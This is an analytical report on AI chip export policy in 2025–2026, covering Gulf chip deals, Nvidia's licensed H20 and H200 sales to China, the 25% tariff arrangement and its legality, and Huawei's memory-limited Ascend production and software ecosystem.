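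Saudi Arabia has gained less so far. Humain still needs licences, and the approval announced in November 2025 covers about 6% of the chips it wants. Nvidia said in October that the conflict with Iran had not changed its plans for the region (Combs 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), but Huang was gone a month later. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but announce fewer new deals. Gulf governments worry that Washington will now approve exports more slowly.

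### Does buying chips bring capability or dependence?

What a country gains from buying American AI chips depends on what it does with them. The first 35,000 GB300s for the UAE's G42 would have about eleven times the rated computing power of the cluster on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. That is enough to train useful models for local languages and industries and to run many others. But it is about 5% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so it won't make the UAE a rival to the frontier labs.

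Owned chips are also harder to take away than access to a model. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, whereas chips already running in Abu Dhabi or Warsaw would have kept working.

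A foreign buyer of American AI chips would still depend on the US for replacements, spare parts and software updates. Since Nvidia brings out a much faster product every year or two, a country that can't buy the next one falls behind gradually. Switching to AMD's chips or Google's TPUs would reduce its dependence on Nvidia but not on the US, because the same export rules cover all three companies' chips.

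Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that small and medium-sized countries can realistically control how they run models, but can't keep up with the leaders in training them. Running a strong open model takes few chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit in the memory of ten B300 chips, though serving a whole population would take many more. In a British and American government test, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated cyberattack, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. A country relying on open models would therefore have to accept weaker models, and the strongest open ones now mostly come from China.

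### The alternatives to buying alone

Several countries could pool their money and share a data centre. Ten countries that each bought 20,000 Blackwells would together have 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough for serious research but less than SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. They would have to agree on where to put the chips and whose work runs first. Pooling makes the most sense for occasional large training runs, which no member could afford alone, but it would not reduce the members' reliance on American suppliers.

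Huawei is the obvious supplier outside American control, but its chips are in limited supply and buying them carries legal risks. BIS concluded in May 2025 that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls, and warned that using them would also violate those controls. A country that bought them could endanger its access to Nvidia's chips, as G42's experience suggests. For now, most governments would probably gain more from threatening to buy Chinese chips during negotiations than from buying them.

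Renting is the quickest option and requires the least capital, which suits a country that doesn't yet know how much compute it needs. Rented compute is also the easiest to lose, because the cloud company can end the contract or Washington can order it to. Governments could negotiate guarantees of access, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, though a guarantee from Washington is only as reliable as the administration that gives it. If G42 succeeds in exporting AI services, poorer countries will be able to rent from Abu Dhabi, but they will depend on the UAE's goodwill as well as America's.

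## What happened when Washington let Nvidia sell to China again?

Nvidia sold only a small share of the chips Washington was willing to license. The US government halted sales of the H20 in April 2025, allowed them again that August in return for part of the revenue, and in December agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. Chinese companies wanted the H200, but Beijing let very few into the country. Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 in November 2026, after one quarter of sizeable sales.

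### The H20 loses its market

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 chip to China. The H20 had few other buyers, so Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplies it had already agreed to buy (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue. The requirement came with no grace period, according to a summary of Nvidia's earnings call by the software company VectorShift. Nvidia therefore could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of orders in the next quarter.

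In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to license H20 sales to China again, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. On sales of $8 billion a quarter, the government would have received $1.2 billion. But Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October, according to VectorShift, so the government's share would be about $7.5 million. Nvidia said large orders never came because of geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

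Nvidia's sales by billing address are a poor guide to how many AI chips reached China. In the quarter to July 2025, customers with Chinese billing addresses bought $2.8 billion of its products (Fortune, 2025), yet Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China (Paoli, 2025). Customers billed in Singapore bought another $10.1 billion, but Nvidia almost always shipped those products elsewhere. Nvidia's separate figures for licensed chips are much more useful.

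### A better chip, with conditions

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the U.S. government received 25% of the sales revenue. The H200's processing score matches the H100's and is nearly seven times the H20's, so it is strong at training as well as inference.

On 15 January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell certain AI chips to China and began judging each application individually. Gibson Dunn's *The Trump Administration’s New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the policy covers chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Blackwell chips, which score nearly 40,000, do not.

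To get a licence, an exporter has to certify that:

- US supply is sufficient to avoid delays for American customers, and the order won't divert factory capacity from more advanced chips for them.
- Total exports of that model to China and Macau will stay within 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States.
- An independent laboratory headquartered in the US has tested the shipment and confirmed its performance.

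If the Chinese buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must also give BIS a list of the people and companies that will use them.

The 50% cap is looser than it sounds. If American users had received 2 million H200s, China could have had 1 million, a third of the combined total. But the cap compares only H200 shipments, and American companies also have Blackwells, TPUs and Trainiums, so China's share of all new compute would be far smaller. Nvidia could also meet the cap without anyone having decided how large America's overall lead should be.

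The new policy applies only to chips shipped from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. Gibson Dunn points out that BIS gave no reason for keeping the older, stricter policy for Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

Gibson Dunn expected only a handful of companies to be able to complete the paperwork. A server maker can't easily certify how many H200s Nvidia has sold across the United States, and Chinese law may bar a Chinese cloud company from handing over its customer list.

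### Why the chips had to pass through the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so there is no commercial reason to ship chips bound for China through America. Sending them that way lets the government collect its 25% as an import tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee "in connection with" an application for an export licence. The 15% revenue share looked open to legal challenge under both laws.

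For a chip worth $30,000, the route works like this:

1. An importer brings the chip from Taiwan into the United States and pays a $7,500 tariff.
2. An independent laboratory tests the shipment.
3. The exporter sends the chip to China under a BIS licence. The government does not refund the tariff, as it often does when a company re-exports imported goods.

If Nvidia sells a chip in China for $30,000 and pays the $7,500 tariff itself, it keeps $15,000 after production costs of $7,500, assuming its usual margin before the tariff. It would keep $22,500 by selling the same chip in America at the same price. The tariff makes Chinese sales less attractive when supply is short, but they remain very profitable.

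The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out the dispute over whether Section 232 authorises this tariff. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that the power to adjust imports includes charging fees. In February 2026 it struck down tariffs based on a different law, but noted that Section 232 authorises duties.

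Opponents argue that this tariff doesn't adjust imports. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and public bodies, so the chips going to China may be the only ones taxed. They also argue that the tariff is effectively a tax on exports, since those chips enter the United States only because BIS requires testing there. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on shipping documents and insurance for exported goods, so courts may strike down this charge too, even though it is called an import tariff.

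Supporters can answer that a company could avoid the tariff by making the chips in the United States, which is the kind of change Section 232 is meant to encourage. They can also point out that some chips for domestic use might still fall outside the exemptions, and that courts have usually deferred to presidents on tariffs. The argument about domestic manufacturing is less convincing because the government announced the 25% charge before it found a tariff to collect it. A 2024 Supreme Court decision may also have weakened the case for deference. No court appears to have ruled on what the ban on licence fees covers.

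The courts may never decide whether the arrangement is legal. Nvidia could probably show that the tariff harms it, but if it won, the government could stop granting licences. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026, but only for access to its records. A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 6875, would generally forbid such licences unless Congress approved them.

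### Approved in Washington, held up in Beijing

Nvidia received its first H200 licence, for a small quantity of chips, in February 2026, according to Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February*. By May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But Beijing had still not formally approved the imports, as MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reported.

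American officials don't seem to have caused most of the delay. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet on 14 July he told Congress that the number of H200s shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

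Beijing relaxed its position slightly that summer. Officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should favour Chinese chips for inference, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. The approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Separating training from inference made sense if Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers without holding back its AI labs, because the H200's advantage over Chinese chips is especially useful in training.

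ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. By early November several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

The table compares these numbers at an assumed price of $30,000 per chip. Nvidia hasn't published its price for Chinese buyers, but a year earlier an eight-chip H200 server sold in mainland China for about 2 million yuan. That is $35,000 to $40,000 per chip, including the rest of the server.

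| Quantity | H200s | Value at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| US licences, if ten firms each got 100,000 | 1 million | $30 billion |
| Reported to be waiting in Hong Kong in November | 600,000 | $18 billion |
| Beijing's reported limit on total approvals | Under 200,000 | Under $6 billion |
| Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October | About 80,000, inferred from revenue | $2.4 billion |

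One million H200s would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025. The 80,000 or so that Nvidia seems to have sold would have added about 8% if they had all reached data centres.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, they would have cost $4,000 each, which is far too little. Nvidia may still own most of them, or buyers may not yet have paid. If the chips came through the United States, someone would have paid about $4.5 billion in tariffs on them with no clear destination for them. Kessler's July testimony also covered Hong Kong, so nearly all of them would have had to arrive in under four months. The number comes from two unnamed people, and I would treat it as evidence of a large backlog rather than a reliable count.

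Companies couldn't easily use 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong either. With their supporting equipment, the chips would need about 870 megawatts. Tom's Hardware reported in August that Hong Kong could not power the chips that had to stay there (*First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

### Did Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips?

By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington still doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. The worldwide memory shortage probably raised both prices, but it can't explain a threefold increase by itself, since Nvidia raised its own prices by about 15%.

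Chinese companies also rushed to order the RTX PRO 5500, a less powerful graphics card that meets US export limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million, worth over $35 billion at list price. According to the Korean report *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026), orders from all Chinese companies exceeded 6 million. Nvidia could make at most about 3 million for the whole world in 2027, and it told some customers to expect 5% to 10% of their orders.

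Buyers probably padded those orders because supply was so short. But a year earlier, Chinese buyers had mostly rejected the RTX 6000D, a card with similar performance, because it cost too much for what it could do. Nvidia has since discontinued the card, and its price in China has reportedly doubled. Chinese companies had become much shorter of compute and were willing to take chips they had recently considered a bad deal.

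They planned to use the new cards mainly for inference, for which Beijing wanted them to buy Chinese chips. It isn't clear how many of the cards Beijing will let them import. Nvidia planned to begin commercial shipments in early 2027.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026, the week after she replaced Huang, Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Hopper is the generation of chips that includes the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

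Kress also said that Nvidia's forecast included no licensed Hopper sales. That means little by itself and matters less than the halt in shipments. In August, Nvidia had also assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China for the October quarter, and then sold $2.4 billion of chips there.

The backlog in Hong Kong was reason enough for Nvidia to stop sending chips, since Beijing wouldn't admit them. The company also had a better use for scarce components in its newer Vera Rubin systems, which customers were waiting for. Stopping lost it little revenue, because the $2.4 billion was only about 2% of that quarter's total.

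Political risk probably mattered too. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee export controls and national security on the day of the announcement. A day earlier, Washington had issued new rules on foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Without an explanation from Nvidia, we can't tell how much political risk mattered compared with the unsold chips.

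Kress's statement covered only licensed Hopper products, so it did not apply to the RTX PRO 5500, which is neither licensed nor a Hopper chip. Some headlines wrongly reported that she had said Nvidia would stop selling all AI chips to China.

### A weak test of restricted selling

At best, this episode shows what happens when the US government allows sales that the Chinese government doesn't want. Sales could not exceed the number of chips that Washington licensed, Nvidia could supply, Beijing let in, or Chinese companies would buy, whichever was smallest. Beijing's limit was probably the smallest for most of 2026, so we don't know how many H200s Nvidia would have sold under American rules alone, or whether the 50% cap would have limited sales.

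The episode suggests that Washington can't restore Nvidia's position in China just by granting licences. When it allowed sales of the H20, Nvidia sold almost none. It then allowed a chip nearly seven times as powerful, which still faced restrictions from Beijing. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. If he is right, an even better American chip might sell more to labs that need it for training, but it probably wouldn't change Beijing's policy.

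The episode also shows that charging for licences raises little money when the buyer's government opposes the trade. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would bring in about $600 million if importers declared their full selling price. Washington could have collected far more if Beijing had let in a million H200s, but China would also have gained much more compute.

We can learn very little about the effects on AI itself. Most of the chips that arrived came after August 2026, and a lab needs time to install them, train a model and release it. The strength of Chinese models released this autumn therefore isn't good evidence of how much the H200 sales helped Chinese labs. We also can't tell whether access to Nvidia's chips would have slowed Huawei, because Beijing kept most of them from competing with Huawei's.

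The months before the April 2025 halt are a better guide to what Nvidia could sell in China when neither government stood in the way. Nvidia was then on course to sell about $7 billion of H20s in a quarter, three times what it later made from licensed H200s, even though the H20 was a much weaker chip.

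## Does refusing chips to a rival speed its own chip industry?

Refusing to sell AI chips to China probably speeds up its chip industry, mostly by pushing developers to write software for Huawei's chips. It does much less to raise Huawei's output, because Huawei already has more orders than it can fill and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits its production. While that shortage lasts, the chips Nvidia sells to China mostly add to the country's compute. The case for selling would be stronger if Huawei had chips to spare.

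### The case for selling

Huang's argument starts with software developers. He told Patel that half of the world's AI developers are in China. A programmer wants code to run on as many machines as possible, so each new Nvidia buyer makes CUDA more useful to everyone else. If Chinese labs can't count on getting Nvidia chips, they have to write for Huawei's Ascend chips instead, and the tools they build make it easier for other labs to switch too.

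Open models could then spread this change to other countries. Chinese developers publish many of the models that anyone can download, and Huang says these currently run best on Nvidia hardware. If a lab designed a model around Ascend chips, a company in India or Kenya that downloaded it might get the best performance from those chips, and so would have a reason to buy them. Huang said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first.

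A closed market also gives Huawei revenue to fund its next chip design, and its engineers learn what to fix when customers' training runs fail. In an interview quoted by the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), Huang said Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls. In August 2026 Nvidia warned investors that its difficulties in China were helping competitors win customers and developers, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

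Huang (2026) argued in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to a Senate committee on 3 December, that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but also that America should get the best chips first and more of them than any other country. The strongest version of his argument is therefore for selling China chips a generation or two old, which are still better than Huawei's.

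Patel doubted that such sales would lock anyone in. American labs already run their models on several kinds of chip, and years of Tesla and iPhone sales in China didn't stop Chinese companies from building successful cars and phones. Huang answered that a driver can quickly switch car brands, but computing platforms such as x86, the processor design in most PCs, are very hard to replace.

The history of Chinese AI partly supports Huang's argument. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) looked at 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware. But Chinese chips were scarce as well as awkward to program in those years, so the figure overstates how much CUDA tied developers to Western hardware. As elsewhere, lock-in would probably be strongest for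 universities and start-ups, and weakest for companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which would buy most of the chips.

### Is telecoms equipment a good comparison?

The history of America's telecoms industry doesn't fit well with Huang's claim to Patel that policies like today's chip controls drove it out of most of the world. Lucent, the leading American maker of telephone network equipment, was selling in China in the 1990s while Huawei was growing there. Lucent declined after the dot-com crash, when telephone companies cut their orders, and it merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia Siemens in 2011. The US government's toughest measures against Huawei came years later.

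The comparison supports part of Huang's warning. Huawei used a large home market to become a major supplier to the rest of the world, and a telephone company that has built its network with one supplier's equipment finds it expensive to switch. But foreign companies were competing in China while Huawei did this, so their sales there didn't prevent its rise. Huawei also had plenty of equipment to export, which it won't have with AI chips until it makes more than China wants to buy.

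### When imports displace a rival's chips

Whether American sales hold Huawei back depends on whether it is short of customers or manufacturing capacity. A simple two-period model shows why. In the first period, Huawei can make 100 units of compute, and the United States decides whether to sell China 60 units. Chinese buyers prefer American chips and buy the rest of what they need from Huawei. In the second period, there are no American sales, and Chinese buyers take everything Huawei makes. Huawei can now make 100 units plus half of what it sold in the first period, because sales bring revenue and experience.

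| First-period demand | American sales | Huawei's first-period sales | Huawei's second-period sales | China's total over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 120 | 220 |
| 300 | 0 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| 300 | 60 | 100 | 150 | 310 |

When demand is 100, every American chip takes a sale from Huawei. China gets no extra compute in the first period and less in the second, because Huawei has grown more slowly. Selling leaves China with 30 fewer units overall. When demand is 300, Huawei sells everything it makes in either case, so the American chips add 60 units.

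Between these extremes, the effect on China's total is

change in China's total = American sales − 1.5 × Huawei's lost sales

Selling American chips to China reduces its compute only if more than two-thirds of them replace chips that Huawei would have sold. With 60 units of American sales, this condition is met when first-period demand is below 120. The threshold would be lower if Huawei learned more from each sale. If each unit Huawei sold added one unit to its capacity, the threshold would fall to half of the American chips.

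Patel pointed to an apparent conflict between two of Huang's claims, that Nvidia would beat Huawei if it could compete in China and that China would have enough compute without Nvidia. Under the model, both can be true if Huawei has spare capacity, because Nvidia's chips would then replace Huawei's. Huang did claim that Huawei had capacity to spare. He said that China had too much chipmaking capacity, that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips, and that it had plenty of logic dies and older HBM. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether Huawei has spare capacity, which outsiders can check.

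The model leaves out two effects, both of which favour selling. Competition from Nvidia could lower Huawei's prices even if Huawei still sells every chip it makes. A lab with both kinds of chip may also assign its best engineers to the Nvidia ones, so Huawei's software could improve more slowly even if Huawei loses no orders.

### Huawei has more customers than chips

This autumn, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, contradicted Huang's account of spare capacity. He said Ascend production fell far short of Chinese demand and urged Huawei's suppliers to work faster and make more. Huawei has no plans for a full overseas launch of its AI chips because of the same shortage, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, had sold out by late August, according to *Huawei's Ascend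 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026).

Prices also point to a shortage. Huxiu cites a Reuters report from September that sellers were asking more than 250,000 yuan for the new Ascend 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. The price of the cheaper 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. Higher memory prices explain part of the increase. Another Chinese designer, Iluvatar CoreX, reportedly doubled its shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips, partly by supplying some it had meant to use itself.

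Xu also said that, judging by Huawei's own data, Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, but he gave no figures. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, put Chinese designers' combined market share above 50% by July. However, market share is a poor measure of how much the controls have helped China's chip industry. If Nvidia sells 90 chips in China and Huawei sells 10, and Washington then bans Nvidia's sales to China, Huawei's share rises from 10% to 100% even if it makes no more chips.

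Huawei's output has grown a lot too. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. But much of this growth depended on Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, so a protected market doesn't explain it. Huawei got about 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC in violation of US controls, and China stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory.

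### Why memory limits Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also weaker, so they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is just under 4% of Nvidia's total, and at most 6% using the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output by adding up the memory the company could get from each source.

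| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips use foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain because it is based on unusual revenue jumps at two Samsung distributors. The total matches Huawei's own expectation, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported it.

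Half of the chips, the 950PRs, are designed to avoid the HBM shortage. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, half the speed of the 910C. Huawei intends it for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte read. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which suits training and generating answers.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis correctly predicted the HBM shortage but missed the importance of this change. They expected Chinese HBM to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends in 2026, close to Epoch AI's current figure of 240,000. But they also predicted that Huawei couldn't make even a million chips without more foreign HBM, and they dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, underestimating how far Huawei could design around the shortage.

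### The forecast to 2030

China's HBM supply should grow quickly. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, was starting production of only 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects this to reach 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers take a larger share.

Nvidia's lead over what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone comes from two things:

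lead in compute = lead in usable HBM × lead in compute per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it makes nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028 its lead in memory falls to 11-fold, but its lead in compute per gigabyte rises to about nine-fold, so it still makes roughly 100 times as much compute. Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents that year. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more than compute for much inference, reaching about 3% of Nvidia's output.

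Chip for chip, Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia because it can't use the best factories. SMIC's most advanced process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. Nvidia's B300 is already nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027. The first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which reached buyers in late 2024, should arrive in late 2028.

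In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumed that China would devote 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but at least 13 times what Huawei makes now.

An increase of that size could reverse the answer for American sales, because imports would start to displace Ascends if Chinese demand grew more slowly than Huawei's output. Demand might well slow, because Chinese AI companies have little revenue to pay for chips. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. However, demand for compute has grown very fast everywhere, and buyers in China currently pay far above normal prices for Nvidia servers.

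### What could upset the forecast

Smuggling more memory would help Huawei but wouldn't close its gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. Slower memory could also help Huawei if new model designs needed less bandwidth, though Nvidia could use the same designs.

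Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 GPUs, and any two can exchange data at full speed. Huawei's next system links 8,192 chips, but data moving between distant chips travels over shared connections that may be congested. How well this works depends on the software and on whether a model's heaviest traffic can stay between neighbouring chips, and Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge the system's performance.

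Its plan for the longer term is to stack two layers of logic on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography machines. Huawei is trying it first on phone chips, because small dies are less likely to contain a defect. If 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, the same rate of defects would leave only about 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies working:

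0.70^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 0.12

A stack works only if both of its dies work. Unless the dies were tested before stacking, about half of the phone stacks would work, but only 1% or 2% of the large AI stacks would. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in its Ascend chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia should have stacked chips of its own.

Huawei may move faster than its published plans. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that the company presented an accelerated roadmap in September and now expects the Ascend 960DT to be ready in the first quarter of 2027. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, used the previous roadmap's date of late 2027 for the 960. But a finished design doesn't guarantee many chips. The 950DT was still in testing this autumn, and Xu expected large deliveries only around the turn of the year.

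A working Chinese alternative to ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines would be the biggest upset. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype, partly from components of old ASML machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines to matter for production until after 2030, and a prototype needs much more development before a factory can run it every day.

### What satellite pictures show at Horinger

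Huawei's Horinger data centre offers a check on these production estimates. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on its buildings. Cooling equipment must remove the heat the chips produce, so its size shows roughly how much power they can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI servers, with capacity for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

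Three of the four buildings appeared to be running by August. In one image, coloured ghosting around the cooling fans showed that they were turning, and in another, water vapour seemed to be rising from a tower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the three buildings are using 170 megawatts, assuming that about 76% of their racks are full, the rate reported for the surrounding district.

Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips Huawei had available about four months before each building opened. Their central estimate for Horinger is 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. That is 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, though the uncertainty about Horinger alone means the share could be from 3% to 12%. Only two other Chinese sites seem likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

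Horinger is also evidence on Huang's claim that China's abundant energy makes up for weaker chips. It gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, compared with roughly 1,200 for Nvidia's Blackwell racks. China may be able to afford the extra electricity, but that won't increase the supply of chips, and the site had already used about 11% of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

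### DeepSeek and Huawei's software

The case for selling looks strongest in software. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, is more than ten years younger, and developers have complained of crashes and poor documentation. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers also found that Huawei's 910C performed about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, below the 76% that its rated speed implies.

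DeepSeek has nevertheless kept working with Huawei's chips. On 30 September 2026 it published software that lets developers use the same Python commands on Huawei's Ascend chips as on Nvidia's. Developers still have to tune and test their models, but they no longer need to start again for each kind of chip. According to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, DeepSeek also plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs. If the cluster used as much power per chip as Epoch AI expects for a future Horinger building, a full gigawatt would supply about 560,000 chips, far more than the 320,000 that Huawei should make this year.

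Other Chinese companies are making the same effort. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular open models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a food-delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If those were 910Cs, they would have about as much computing power as 38,000 H100s, which is enough to train a serious model but small by the standards of American frontier labs.

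Scarcity probably did cause some of this work. Labs that can't get Nvidia chips have to find the faults in Huawei's software, and Huawei can use what they learn in its next design. Epoch AI thinks this could become a self-reinforcing cycle but has barely begun. It compares the process to the way Nvidia has benefited from working with American labs. Chinese labs still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

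But DeepSeek's tools also give less reason to fear that the world will end up locked in to Huawei. They make it easier for Chinese labs to leave Nvidia, but also to switch back later. If the same code runs on both companies' chips, a foreign company that downloads a Chinese model can run it on Nvidia hardware with little extra work. Huawei has also added support in the Ascend 950 for the way of running programs that CUDA is based on, which should make it easier to move code in either direction.

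### Does Beijing want self-sufficiency anyway?

China's push to make its own chips began long before the American controls. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the country's most ambitious chip programme to 2014 and 2015 and puts public funding since then at about $150 billion. The aim was for Chinese companies to supply 70% of the chips the country used by 2025, but they supplied about 30%.

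CSIS argues that the controls succeeded where those subsidies had failed. Chinese companies had long resisted official pressure to buy inferior local products, but the risk of losing foreign supplies gave them a commercial reason to do so. Before the controls tightened, Chinese firms made 10% to 15% of the chipmaking equipment sold in China. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%.

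That is good evidence that the controls strengthened the effort, but it doesn't show by how much, because over the same years government orders to buy Chinese equipment were getting stricter and Chinese products were improving. CSIS also thinks most of the gains were probably in equipment for older kinds of chips. A toolmaker that supplies a car-chip factory gains money and experience, but it may be many years from making the machines Huawei needs.

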